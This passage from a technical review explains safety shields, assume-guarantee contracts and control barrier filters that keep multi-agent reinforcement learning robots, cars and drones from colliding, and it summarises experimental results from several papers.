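In another experiment, four agents, too many for a central shield, crossed an open area. They learned with MADDPG, a neural-network algorithm that trains agents centrally but lets each act separately. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in a task with crossing paths and about 14,419 times in a task where each agent swapped places with the one opposite. Agents with factored shields never collided in either task. Shielded and unshielded agents earned similar rewards in the first task, but the unshielded agents earned more in the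 second.

The proof rules out collisions when the model matches the simulator, so their absence mainly confirms that the software worked. The rewards are more informative because they show that agents could often learn good policies under a shield. The tests were small and used algorithms that are now old.

### Shields that merge and split

Fixed borders can delay agents even when their moves are safe. If one agent wants to enter a cell that another is leaving, its shield may block the move because it can't determine whether the neighbouring shield will let the other agent in. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) replaces fixed regions with shields that follow the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield. When agents come near each other, their shields merge into one that checks their joint action. The merged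 shield splits again when they move apart.

The shields have to be recomputed as agents move, so Xiao and colleagues shortened the game. Their algorithm searches for actions that avoid a violation within the next k steps. This makes shielding possible in spaces too large to analyse in advance, but gives up the guarantee that the system can stay safe forever. With a horizon of three steps, a car that needs five steps to stop can pass the check when it is four steps from a wall. Their safety proof does not rule out such cases, because it does not show that a safe action will remain when the shield is next recomputed. A horizon long enough to cover the braking time would avoid this particular problem.

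On grid maps with four agents, both factored and dynamic shields prevented all collisions, but agents needed fewer steps with dynamic shields. Xiao and colleagues also tested up to 12 agents in an unbounded space where agents had momentum and could brake. In a task where agents spread out to reach separate targets, MADDPG with a safety term in the reward averaged 1.3 collisions with 4 agents, 10.0 with 8 and 38.2 with 12. With dynamic shields, MADDPG had no collisions and earned higher rewards at every team size. A method based on barrier functions also prevented every collision, and its rewards were slightly higher than those with dynamic shields for 4 agents but lower for 12.

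These tests gave the shield the true dynamics. A further experiment omitted the brake action and used a neural network to learn the dynamics from 300,000 samples of experience. The safety rate, measured over time steps, stayed above 90 per cent but below 100. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the learned model can undermine the guarantee. Their method also loses its computational advantage if all the agents gather in one place, because the shields then merge into a single central shield.

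### Shields based on probabilities

A shield that treats every possible event as certain to happen may leave no safe action. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, instead assume known probabilities for the other agents' behavior. While the controlled agent travels to its next decision point, the shield calculates the risk of each action it could take there, up to a fixed horizon. It blocks an action if its risk exceeds the safest action's by too much. This replaces the hard guarantee with a limit on risk, which depends on the other agents keeping to the assumed probabilities, and learning agents may not do so.

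Small risks can also add up. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues describe a four-step task in which a risky action fails with probability 0.1 and the total risk must not exceed 0.1. A shield that checks only whether the agent could still act safely from that point on will approve the risky action at every step. An agent that takes it all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

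Probabilistic logic shields make risky actions less likely instead of blocking them. The method comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), and Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to several agents under the name SMARL. Each agent has a short program of logical rules with probabilities attached, which calculates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then changes the agent's policy π to

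π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose each car at the junction goes half the time, and each car's shield is given this probability for the other car. Going is then safe with probability 0.5 and yielding with probability 1, so the car's overall probability of being safe is 0.75. The shield multiplies the probability of going by 0.5/0.75, which lowers it from one half to one third. If both cars have such a shield, they collide at one in nine meetings instead of one in four.

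Chatterji and Acar proved that the shielded joint policy is at least as safe as the original, as measured by each agent's own program. They state that this does not guarantee safety at every step. The programs also tend to cover only the next step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that a program can include later steps, but that specifying them exactly may be cumbersome.

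Most of the SMARL experiments tested cooperation, where "safe" meant following a desired norm. In a stag hunt, two agents do well if both hunt a stag, but an agent that hunts one alone does badly. Hunting hares brings a small, certain reward. Unshielded agents settled on hares and earned about 2 per round, while agents with a shield that forbade hunting hares earned 5. In a grid version, a shield that strongly favoured cooperation raised the total reward per episode from about 16 to 393. The average safety score was 0.95, so compliance was high but incomplete.

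The shields helped produce these gains by steering agents toward a preferred behaviour, so the results depend on the designer choosing a good norm. In a game where contributing to a common fund lost money, shields that made agents contribute lowered the average reward.

A probabilistic shield can enforce a hard constraint if its program gives an unsafe action a safety of exactly zero, because the agent then never chooses that action. At the junction, at least one car's shield would have to rule out "go" completely.

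## Can each agent carry its own shield?

A central shield must receive every agent's proposed action and be able to overrule it before any agent moves. Cars on different roads, or robots with a weak radio link, may not have a fast enough connection for that. Computing the shield can also take too long, because the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling tried to compute a central shield for three cars driving in a row, two of them controlled by agents. They stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3 per cent complete.

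A local shield restricts only one agent's actions and doesn't communicate with the other shields. But collision avoidance is a joint constraint, so engineers have to divide it among the agents before the system runs.

### What separate permissions can allow

Local shields give each car at the junction its own list of permitted actions. The cars choose independently, so every combination of permitted actions has to be safe. Adalat and colleagues call such a set of combinations a rectangle, because it fills a rectangular block in the table of joint actions.

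If each shield permits only actions that are safe against any action the other car could take, both cars yield forever. But an action only needs to be safe against the actions the other car's shield permits. If B's shield permits only "yield", A's shield can permit both "go" and "yield". This keeps two of the three safe joint actions and gives A the right of way.

B doesn't have to wait forever, because permissions can change with the situation. If the cars have synchronised clocks, for example, A's shield could permit "go" only on even steps and B's only on odd ones. This also breaks the tie between cars that run identical networks, because their shields differ.

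### Splitting a central shield

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives an algorithm that splits a central shield into local ones before training. For each situation, the algorithm picks any safe joint action and adds each agent's part of it to that agent's list of allowed actions. It then considers the agents' other actions one at a time, and adds an action only if every new combination would be safe.

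Suppose the algorithm starts with (yield, yield) at the junction. Adding "go" to A's list creates one new combination, (go, yield), which is safe. Adding "go" to B's list would then create (yield, go) and (go, go), and the algorithm rejects it because (go, go) is unsafe. If it had considered B first, B would have had the right of way. The order doesn't affect safety, but it can affect how much reward the team earns.

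Each local shield also has to track the situation without seeing what the other agents did. If several agents control valves and water flows only intermittently through an open valve, an agent that sees no flow can't tell whether another agent's valve is closed. Its shield may then apply the wrong permissions if the correct ones depend on that valve. The algorithm therefore also rejects any action that would leave the shields unable to determine their next state from what the agents observe.

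Melcer and colleagues proved that the local shields together enforce the same safety rule as the central one. On grid maps with two agents, the central shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the local shields permitted 22.07. In a second environment, where the agents had momentum, the figures were 21.67 and 20.81. These averages cover all the shields' states, including many where the agents are too far apart to collide. The local shields' extra restrictions fall mainly in states where the agents compete for space.

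Agents had no collisions on the grid maps with either local shields or a central one. Melcer and colleagues judged the rewards comparable, but agents with local shields earned less in six of eight settings. The gap was largest on the Pentagon map with random starting positions, where agents averaged 80.3 with local shields and 88.4 with a central one. Local shields did better in the momentum environment when agents could see positions but not speeds. With random starts, agents there averaged 80.5 with local shields, 70.8 with a central shield and 33.2 with no shield.

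Splitting a shield is much faster than computing one. For the grid maps, computing the central shield took about five minutes and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. But the method still has to compute the central shield first, so computation still grows exponentially even though the method removes the need for communication.

### When agents see different things

The 2022 method requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information, such as their relative positions. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops this requirement. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only the first agent can tell the states apart. If the shields fix the first agent's action, the second agent doesn't know whether to match it.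 If they fix the second agent's action, the first agent can always respond correctly.

A good split in one state therefore depends on the splits in all the states that an agent might confuse with it. The researchers encoded this as a problem for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. The solver chooses one split per state so that no agent ever has an empty list. The general problem is undecidable, so the method sometimes fails even when suitable shields exist.

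They tested it with two agents that had to move at every step and could see only adjacent squares. Each had a flashlight that revealed the other agent within five squares for one step and then had to recharge. The table gives the average reward on a six-by-six grid:

| Recharge time | Local shields, no memory | Local shields, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
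| 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 |

The unshielded agents had 7.2 safety violations per 100 episodes with the shorter recharge time and 5.5 with the longer one. Local shields prevented these violations but lowered the reward, especially when agents had to act for longer without seeing each other. Memory helped because an agent could use a recent observation of an empty area to move safely for a short time.

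Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build shields with more memory. Each shield tracks every situation consistent with what its agent has observed so far. This can protect even agents that see nothing, if the designer specifies a safe sequence of moves in advance. Yang and Yoshida tested a cautious and a permissive shield with agents moving at random on a crowded four-by-four grid. With two agents that could see one square around them, neither shield allowed a collision, but both agents reached their targets in only 5.5 per cent of runs with the cautious shield, compared with 90.6 per cent with the permissive one.

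With three agents, the permissive shield ran out of actions it could guarantee to be safe in 41.4 per cent of runs. This fell to 2.2 per cent when the agents could see two squares around them. Once a shield runs out of such actions, it cannot prevent further collisions by itself, so a working system would need some other safe response.

### Guarantees in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute a local shield for each agent without computing a central one. Each local shield is computed from only the variables its agent can observe, and can rely on what other agents' shields guarantee. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for verifying large systems one component at a time.

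Their main example is a line of ten cars, nine of them controlled by agents. Each agent sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 metres. Cars that collide stop and no longer respond to their agents. Without any assumptions, only the rear car can have a local shield, because any other car might be hit from behind and lose control of the gap ahead. The other shields can be built on the assumption that the car behind will never hit theirs. The rear car's shield guarantees this for the second car from the back, whose shield guarantees it for the third, and so on up the line.

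In general, if φᵢ is the safety property that agent i must maintain, its shield may assume φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁ but none of the later properties. Brorholt and colleagues proved that the shields together then enforce all the properties. The order prevents circular reasoning. At the junction, if each car's shield could assume that the other car would prevent a collision, both shields would permit "go" and the cars could crash.

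Local shields took far less time to compute than a central one. To make a central shield feasible for three cars, the researchers reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres. The central shield then took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for local ones. With the full 200-metre range, one local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine agents could use copies of it.

The same guarantees also simplify training. Once the shields rule out collisions from behind, a car's behaviour no longer affects the car ahead of it. The agents can learn one at a time, from the front of the line to the back, the reverse of the order in which the shields rely on each other. Each agent trains behind cars whose policies are already final, so its experience does not become outdated. If every agent finds a unique best policy, no agent can do better without making another worse off. But each agent minimises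 only its own cost, so the team's total cost may not be the lowest possible.

The cost in these tests was the sum of the gaps between cars, so driving closer together lowered it. Agents trained in order reached an average cost of 26,435, compared with 71,871 for shielded agents that acted at random. One unshielded policy, trained with a penalty, reached 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing.

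Engineers have to write the guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. The method also fails when no suitable order exists. For example, two robots carrying a long plank must each keep one end off the ground, and both ends fall if either robot lets go. Neither robot can come first in the order, because neither can keep its end up without the other.

### Contracts that agents rely on together

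Adalat and colleagues handle mutual reliance by checking all the agents' commitments together. Each agent has a local obligation, a safety rule in temporal logic about things relevant to that agent. A contract is a list of obligations, one per agent. At the junction, one possible contract is:

- Car A never goes while B is crossing.
- Car B never goes while A is waiting or crossing.

This contract prevents collisions and gives A priority when both cars are waiting, but B can still cross when A is absent. Swapping A and B produces a contract that favours B.

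Before training, software certifies a contract by checking first that the obligations together imply the global safety rule, and then that local shields can enforce those obligations. For the second check, it translates each obligation into an automaton and combines these automata with the model of the environment, much as for a central shield. Each combined state records the environment's state and the status of every obligation.

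The second check starts with W₀, the set of all combined states, and repeatedly removes states that the shields cannot keep safe:

Wₖ₊₁ = T(Wₖ).

Here T(W) contains every state in which no agent has broken its obligation and the software can find a suitable rectangle. A suitable rectangle gives each agent a non-empty list of actions, such that every combination of one action from each list leads only to states in W, whatever the environment does. The process stops when applying T removes no more states, and the remaining set is called a fixed point. The software certifies the contract if the starting state belongs to this set.

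When both cars are waiting at the junction, the contract above passes with the lists {go, yield} for A and {yield} for B, which become the cars' action masks. If several rectangles are suitable, the software chooses the one with the most permitted actions in total. After training, each agent must be able to work out its own mask from the contract and its own observations, but it doesn't need to know the other agents' masks.

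### Why the circular reasoning is sound

Mutual reliance is dangerous when each agent's safety at a given step depends on an unproven assumption about the other at the same step. The fixed-point check avoids this by working forward one step at a time. All obligations hold at the start. If they hold at one step and the system is in the certified set, every combination of permitted actions keeps it in the set, where they hold again. By induction, they hold at every step.

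If an obligation ever failed, there would be a first failure. Just before it, all the obligations still held and every agent chose an action from its mask. But the software has already checked all those combinations and found that none leads to a failure.

The two robots can therefore carry their plank safely. While both ends are up, each robot's mask permits only "hold", and when both robots hold, both ends stay up for the next step. Each robot relies on the other, but the software has checked their masks together, so neither mask depends on an unproven assumption.

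### Choosing a contract during training

A safe contract can still be a poor one, for example if it gives priority to the quieter road. Adalat and colleagues build a library of certified contracts before training, then use a bandit algorithm to choose among them. Such algorithms balance trying different options against repeating the one that has worked best. The agents train for a block of five or ten episodes under one contract, and the bandit records their average team reward. After trying every contract once, it chooses the contract C with the highest value of

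μ_C + β √(log(1 + N) / N_C),

where μ_C is the average reward under C, N_C is the number of blocks trained under C, and N is the total for all contracts, counted as at least 1. The second term favours contracts that the agents have rarely tried, and β sets its strength. The agents' policies keep improving, so old results become less relevant. After each block, the algorithm therefore multiplies the weight of all earlier results by 0.95.

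The bandit changes contracts only between episodes and chooses only certified ones, so exploring them does not endanger safety. The agents must agree on the current contract and may share their total rewards between blocks, but they don't need to communicate during an episode or after training.

Adalat and colleagues also proved that if some contract in the library permits the best safe policy, the best policy available under the library earns as much reward. They did not prove that training will find that policy. The library may also lack such a contract, because the search considers only short formulas and a limited number of combinations.

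### Results in six environments

The experiments compared 15 algorithmic variants in six simulated environments, with three training runs of a million steps for each setting. The variants included unshielded agents, agents trained with constraints, and agents with different types of shield. One comparison used unilateral shields, called "factorised" in the paper, whose masks must be safe whatever the other agents do. The upper benchmark was a central shield with a single network that chose every agent's action.

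In three of the environments, no unilateral shield existed for the chosen safety rule. In Connector, for instance, agents must keep out of cells reserved for another agent's route. An agent can't force a teammate off its route, so it can't guarantee by itself that the route stays clear. A contract can instead make the teammate responsible for staying out.

Pressure Plate has a similar problem. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, heads for a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A unilateral shield has to allow for a holder stepping off its plate at any time, so the comparison replaced this rule with a stricter one that kept the runner out of the doorways altogether. Under the contract, the holders must stay on their plates, so the runner can go through.

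As with central shields, the rewards are more informative than the absence of violations. In the environments where unilateral shields were possible, agents using contracts earned more than agents using unilateral shields and approached the rewards of the central benchmark, which supports the claim that contracts recover useful coordination. But the comparison did not include the methods of Melcer and colleagues or Brorholt and colleagues, which also let agents take advantage of restrictions on their teammates.

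The table shows how many contracts the software considered, how many it certified, and the average training time in hours. Each agent with a local shield trained its own policy with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The central benchmark also used PPO.

| Environment | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Unilateral shields | Contract shields | Central shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
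| Car Platoon | 12,001 | 22 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Connector | 4,097 | 81 | not possible | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Flatland (trains) | 4,097 | 337 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 4,097 | 390 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Pressure Plate | 2 | 1 | 0.92 (stricter rule) | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | 1,369 | 16 | not possible | 0.96 | 1.23 |

Training with contracts took at most about 10 per cent longer than training the same agents without shields. This comparison excludes building the library, which may take the most computation. For each contract, the software has to analyse the states of the whole team, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. The experiments did not test this growth, because every environment had only two or three learning agents.

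The experiments also tested the bandit only lightly. Pressure Plate had a single certified contract, so the bandit had no choice to make. In the other environments, the final library contained at most two contracts stricter than the global safety rule.

Contracts can also cover whole tasks. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) require each subtask to succeed with a set probability within a time limit. Any agent that can meet those terms can take over the subtask. Their teams completed every final test episode in three environments, and comparable methods needed roughly 7 to 11 times as much training time. The contracts specify only a probability of success, so they do not provide a hard safety guarantee.

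### Comparing the methods

All three ways of building local shields can work without communication after training, but they differ in what they require and what they give up:

| | Splitting a central shield | Guarantees in a fixed order | Certified contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information needed at run time** | The same safety-relevant observations for all agents, in the 2022 version | Each agent's own observations | Enough for each agent to work out its own mask |
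| **Safe behaviour lost** | About 4 to 5 per cent of safe joint actions in two tests | Anything the handwritten guarantees exclude | Anything that no contract in the library permits |
| **Assumption about teammates** | All use shields from the same split | Agents earlier in the order keep their guarantees | All keep their obligations under the same contract |
| **Main computing cost** | A central shield for the whole team | One small shield per agent | A check of the whole team's states for each contract |

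Fixed-order guarantees are the most practical choice for large teams whose dependencies run in one direction, as in a line of cars. Contracts suit small teams whose members depend on one another. Splitting is simplest when engineers already have a central shield. Contracts are still subject to the limit on separate permissions, because each one gives the agents a rectangle of joint actions. At the junction, a contract can therefore allow at most two of the three safe joint actions in any one situation, but the team can learn which two are more useful.

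All three methods also need a model and a safety rule. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, presents a way to learn shields when engineers can supply neither. The method is for cooperative agents that see the full state.

A local shield may not protect an agent from a teammate whose shield comes from a different set. Even if two manufacturers' sets of shields are each provably safe on their own, they can clash, just as the cars' learned conventions can, because each set may give the right of way to a different road. To prevent this, the manufacturers have to agree on a common split, order or contract before their cars drive together.

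## How does a barrier filter correct continuous actions?

A shield picks from a finite list of actions, such as "go" and "yield". But steering and braking are continuous, and a car about to brake slightly too late needs only a small correction. Barrier filters, which come from control theory, make such corrections and keep a system safe without listing every state it could reach.

### A speed limit for the safety margin

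The filter uses a safety margin h, a number that depends on the state. It is positive when the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative when the limit is violated. If two robots must stay 1 m apart, h can be the distance between them minus 1 m. The safe set is all states where h is at least 0.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s, in which Nagumo showed that a system stays in the safe set if and only if h is not falling at the moments when it equals zero. A controller that applies this rule only at the limit has to stop all approach at once. Some later methods required h never to fall at all, which would stop two robots from ever moving closer together. The modern condition is less strict:

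dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive rate. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero.

If h always falls as fast as the condition allows, it follows the curve h(0)·e^(−αt), which approaches zero without crossing it. Every other permitted path stays on or above this curve, so a system that starts in the safe set remains there. If a disturbance pushes the system out, h becomes negative and the condition forces it to rise again. Engineers call h a control barrier function if every state has at least one available action that satisfies the condition.

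### The nearest allowed action

When the policy proposes an action u₀, the filter looks for the closest action u that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on the action. The problem is then a quadratic program, a standard type that a computer can solve at every control step. If u₀ already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

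Suppose two robots face each other on a line, 3 m apart, and must stay 1 m apart. The margin is 2 m. With α = 0.5 per second, it may shrink by at most 1 m/s. Each robot proposes to drive towards the other at 1 m/s, which would close the gap at 2 m/s. The filter therefore minimises

(u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − 1)² subject to u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1,

and gives each robot 0.5 m/s. Once they are 2 m apart, each may drive at only 0.25 m/s. After four seconds they are still about 1.27 m apart.

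The smallest correction can differ from the one a person would choose. For example, if the first robot's proposed speed is 2 m/s and the second robot is parked, the filter slows the first to 1.5 m/s and makes the second back away at 0.5 m/s.

The rate α determines how early the filter acts. If each robot's proposed speed is 1 m/s, the filter starts to slow the robots when they are 5 m apart if α is 0.5, but only when they are 1.4 m apart if α is 5.

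Like a shield, a barrier filter can keep agents safe without ensuring that they make progress. If the two robots are trying to swap places on the line, they end up almost stationary, just over 1 m apart. Two cars can get stuck in the same way at a junction if a filter slows them equally.

### One constraint for every pair

A team of n robots needs one such constraint for every pair, or n(n − 1)/2 in total, which is 45 constraints for 10 robots and 190 for 20. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), the joint program for 20 agents took 16.9 milliseconds to solve, a third of the time available for each control step. Like a central shield, the joint program also needs every agent's state and proposed action in one place.

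To avoid this, engineers can divide each pair's condition between its two members. In the example, the robots may close the gap at 1 m/s in total, so each could be limited to 0.5 m/s. If both keep to their limits, the pair's condition holds, and neither needs to know the other's proposed action. However, the split rules out some safe joint actions, as local shields do. When one robot is parked, the joint filter lets the other approach at 1 m/s, but the split still limits it to 0.5 m/s.

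An equal split is a poor fit for robots with different brakes. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, use a margin that takes braking into account:

h = √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(d − D)) − v.

Here d is the distance between the robots, D the minimum allowed distance, v their closing speed, and aᵢ and aⱼ their maximum accelerations. The square root is the highest closing speed at which the robots can stay at least D apart if both brake fully. Robot i is responsible for the fraction aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ) of the pair's condition. For example, if one robot can brake at 3 m/s² and the other at 1 m/s², and together they must brake at 2 m/s², the first brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the second at 0.5 m/s².

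Wang and colleagues tested their filter on four real robots of two types. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where outside users can run their code on a swarm of small robots. The laboratory uses the same kind of filter to prevent collisions, and ten of its robots swapped places with the filter active.

The proof for a split condition assumes that the filter acts continuously, but real controllers update in steps. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, point out that two vehicles' movements interact during a step because the direction between them changes. Each vehicle can then satisfy its half of the condition while the pair violates the whole. The split also fails if one robot ignores its half. A filter can guard against this by assuming the worst possible action from the other robot, but its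 own robot must then keep a greater distance.

### When no safe action is left

The robots on the line could change speed instantly, so the filter always had a solution. A car controls its acceleration, and its brakes have a limit. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 6), or about 8.3 m, to stop.

Suppose that h is the distance to a stationary car ahead and that α is 2 per second. The condition then allows a speed of up to 2h, so the filter lets the car continue at 10 m/s until it is 5 m away. Even with full braking from there, it hits the other car at about 6.3 m/s. The quadratic program is infeasible, meaning that it has no solution that respects the brake limit.

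For systems controlled through acceleration, the usual approach is a high-order barrier function, which applies the condition twice in succession. With both rates set to 1 per second, it requires

d²h/dt² + 2·dh/dt + h ≥ 0.

For a car travelling at a steady v m/s, this filter first acts at a distance of 2v metres. At 10 m/s it acts at 20 m, which is early enough. But the car needs v²/12 metres to stop, so above 24 m/s the filter acts too late. At 30 m/s, for example, it acts at 60 m, but the car needs 75 m to stop.

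Xu and colleagues identify this mismatch as a general weakness of filters that look only one step ahead. The condition lets the margin shrink by a fixed fraction per step at any speed, but the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. They distinguish a candidate barrier function, which only describes the safe states, from a valid one, which guarantees that a permitted action exists in each of them. No general method produces valid barrier functions for systems with limited controls. A designer can easily construct one for a single car on a straight road by subtracting the stopping distance from the margin, but this is much harder for a vehicle that also steers or has several neighbours.

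One workaround is to let the filter violate constraints but penalize the violations. Gadipudi and colleagues could enforce hard constraints on robots that set their velocity directly. For robots that set their acceleration, they added penalized slack variables, which measure how far each constraint is violated. The supervisor then relies on penalties, as reward design does. Its optimization problem always has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe.

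### Backup policies

Another remedy is to check, before every action, that the system could still stop safely afterwards. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) develops this idea for teams as multi-agent model predictive shielding. The backup policy is to brake as hard as possible and then stay still. A state is recoverable if a simulation of this policy brings every robot to rest without a collision.

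Suppose the car's controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so the car travels 1 m per step at 10 m/s. The shield lets the car continue as long as at least 8.3 m will remain after the next step. The shield therefore starts braking when the obstacle is less than about 9.3 m away, instead of 5 m.

In a team, the simplest version makes every robot brake as soon as one of them is in danger. MAMPS tries to stop as few as it can:

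1. It simulates one step in which every robot follows its learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy to find out which robots could still stop safely.
3. It switches any robot that could not to the backup policy and repeats the check, because a braking robot may now be in another's way.
4. If the check still fails and there are no more robots to switch in this way, it makes all of them brake.

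Suppose the middle robot of three is heading for an obstacle. MAMPS first makes it brake. The robot on the right would then run into the middle robot, so MAMPS makes that one brake too. The robot on the left can carry on.

The safety proof uses the same induction as for other shields. If all robots brake from a recoverable state, they always reach another recoverable state, so MAMPS always has a safe choice. The simulation includes the robots' brake limits, which avoids the problem of the late filter. But the proof assumes a deterministic system and an exact simulation of it. The shield also needs access to every robot's state and learned policy.

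The MAMPS experiments used policies trained by MADDPG, whose reward included a collision penalty. With four robots and four obstacles, the policies alone kept a robot safe for a whole episode less than half the time. With MAMPS, no robot collided in any of the 500 test episodes. Making all robots brake together was equally safe, but robots under MAMPS reached their goals far more often, in many cases about ten times as often. With three robots, they did so almost as often as without a shield, but with four they did so much less often, probably because robots got in each other's way more and kept having to brake.

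Replacing an action can also cause a sudden jump from normal driving to full braking. Xu and colleagues' Backup-Horizon filter makes the same kind of braking prediction but changes the proposed action only as much as necessary.

### Constraints that conflict

A filter can also have no safe action available because its constraints conflict. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that a quadratic program may be infeasible even when each constraint can be satisfied on its own. For example, a robot between two others may be able to avoid either one by moving away from it, but not both at once.

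*Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Yang and He, 2026) constructs an example in which a drone must stay within 500 m of two radio stations. The stations are 200 m apart, and the drone is flying away from both at about 20 m/s. It can accelerate by at most 2 m/s² along each axis. To stay in range of one station, the drone can brake and steer towards it, but steering towards one station takes the drone away from the other.

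For each possible acceleration, Yang and He calculated the margin by which it met or missed each constraint. They then found the acceleration whose smallest margin was largest. If that margin is negative, no acceleration satisfies every constraint. At first, the drone had a margin of 12 m/s². Half a second later, after following the standard filter's command, it would still have had a margin of between 0.15 and 0.34 m/s² for either constraint alone, but it would have been 0.19 m/s² short of satisfying both. The filter gives no warning of this because its program still has a solution when it issues the command.

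The remedy is a controller that looks one step ahead. It compares nine commands, ranging from the standard filter's choice to the one that leaves the most room, and picks the smallest change that keeps enough room at the next step. In tests, four simulated drones had to reach a ship while staying in radio contact. In a demanding version of the task, the standard filter became infeasible in all 20 runs, while the new controller completed all 20. In an easier version, both completed every run, and the new controller never changed a command. The method gives earlier warning of a conflict, but it does not prove that a safe action will always remain.

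Some sets of constraints can never conflict. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves this for systems that must keep several quantities between upper and lower limits, provided that the controls are unbounded and affect these quantities independently. A large team of robots cannot control all the distances between its members independently. For example, six robots on a flat surface have 15 distances between them but only 12 controls, two for each robot.

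### Training agents to avoid conflicts

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) combines learning with filtering. The filter handles one pair of agents at a time, and MARL trains the agents to avoid situations in which the filter would have to handle several pairs at once.

The filter relies on reachability analysis, which computes V, the greatest minimum distance that two agents can keep from each other if both do their best to avoid a collision. If V is at least the required separation r, the pair can stay safe. The margin is h = V − r. Because V accounts for the agents' speed and acceleration limits, h is a valid barrier for the pair, except at isolated points where V is not smooth. For simulated air taxis, computing V took less than an hour and has to be done only once, before the taxis fly.

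Repeating the analysis for three or more agents quickly requires too much computation, because each agent adds variables. In a simulation of three air taxis, every pair started in its own safe set. All three tried to avoid each other, but they still came too close. In reachability analysis, such a starting state is called a leaky corner.

The design reduces this danger in three layers:

- The learned policy chooses an action. During training, an agent pays a penalty if more than one other agent is within its conflict range and approaching. Beyond this range, another agent cannot force a violation even if it tries to.
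- The agent then identifies the neighbour with the smallest safety margin.
- The filter corrects the action with respect to that neighbour.

An agent receives no penalty for a single neighbour within the conflict range, because the filter can handle that case. The penalty therefore only has to make conflicts between constraints less common, not prevent collisions by itself. The filter stays off for the first half of training, and the required separation then grows gradually, so that the agents do not become too cautious before they have learned the task.

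In simulations with four drones, the layered method and a standard barrier filter both always kept the drones at a safe distance. With eight drones flying between two lines of positions, the standard filter allowed them to come too close in 8.8 per cent of the recorded data, and DG-PPO, a method that learns its barrier, did so in 9.1 per cent. The layered method always kept them at a safe distance, and every drone using it reached its goal.

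The air taxis were a harder test, because they have to keep flying at 30 m/s or more and so cannot stop as a backup. They had to stay 1,500 feet (about 460 m) apart. The table compares three ways of training the policy, with violations as a share of the recorded data:

| Training | Travel time, 8 taxis merging | Violations | Travel time, 16 taxis crossing | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
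| Filter only | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

The full method was the fastest and had the fewest violations in both scenarios, though at the crossing it was barely safer than training with neither a filter nor a penalty. Violations still occurred in both scenarios, so the hard constraint did not hold. Choi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only pairs of agents. They also prove that an agent can avoid all its neighbours if every pair is in its safe set and at most one neighbour is within the conflict range, but the neighbours' manoeuvres may still interfere with one another.

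Three small drones also flew through two shared waypoints. With the layered method, they finished in 12.95 seconds. With a policy trained without the filter but flown with it, they took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from the others at a waypoint and that drone had to go back for a second pass. Both flights were safe, so the benefit of training with the filter was speed.

### Learned barriers

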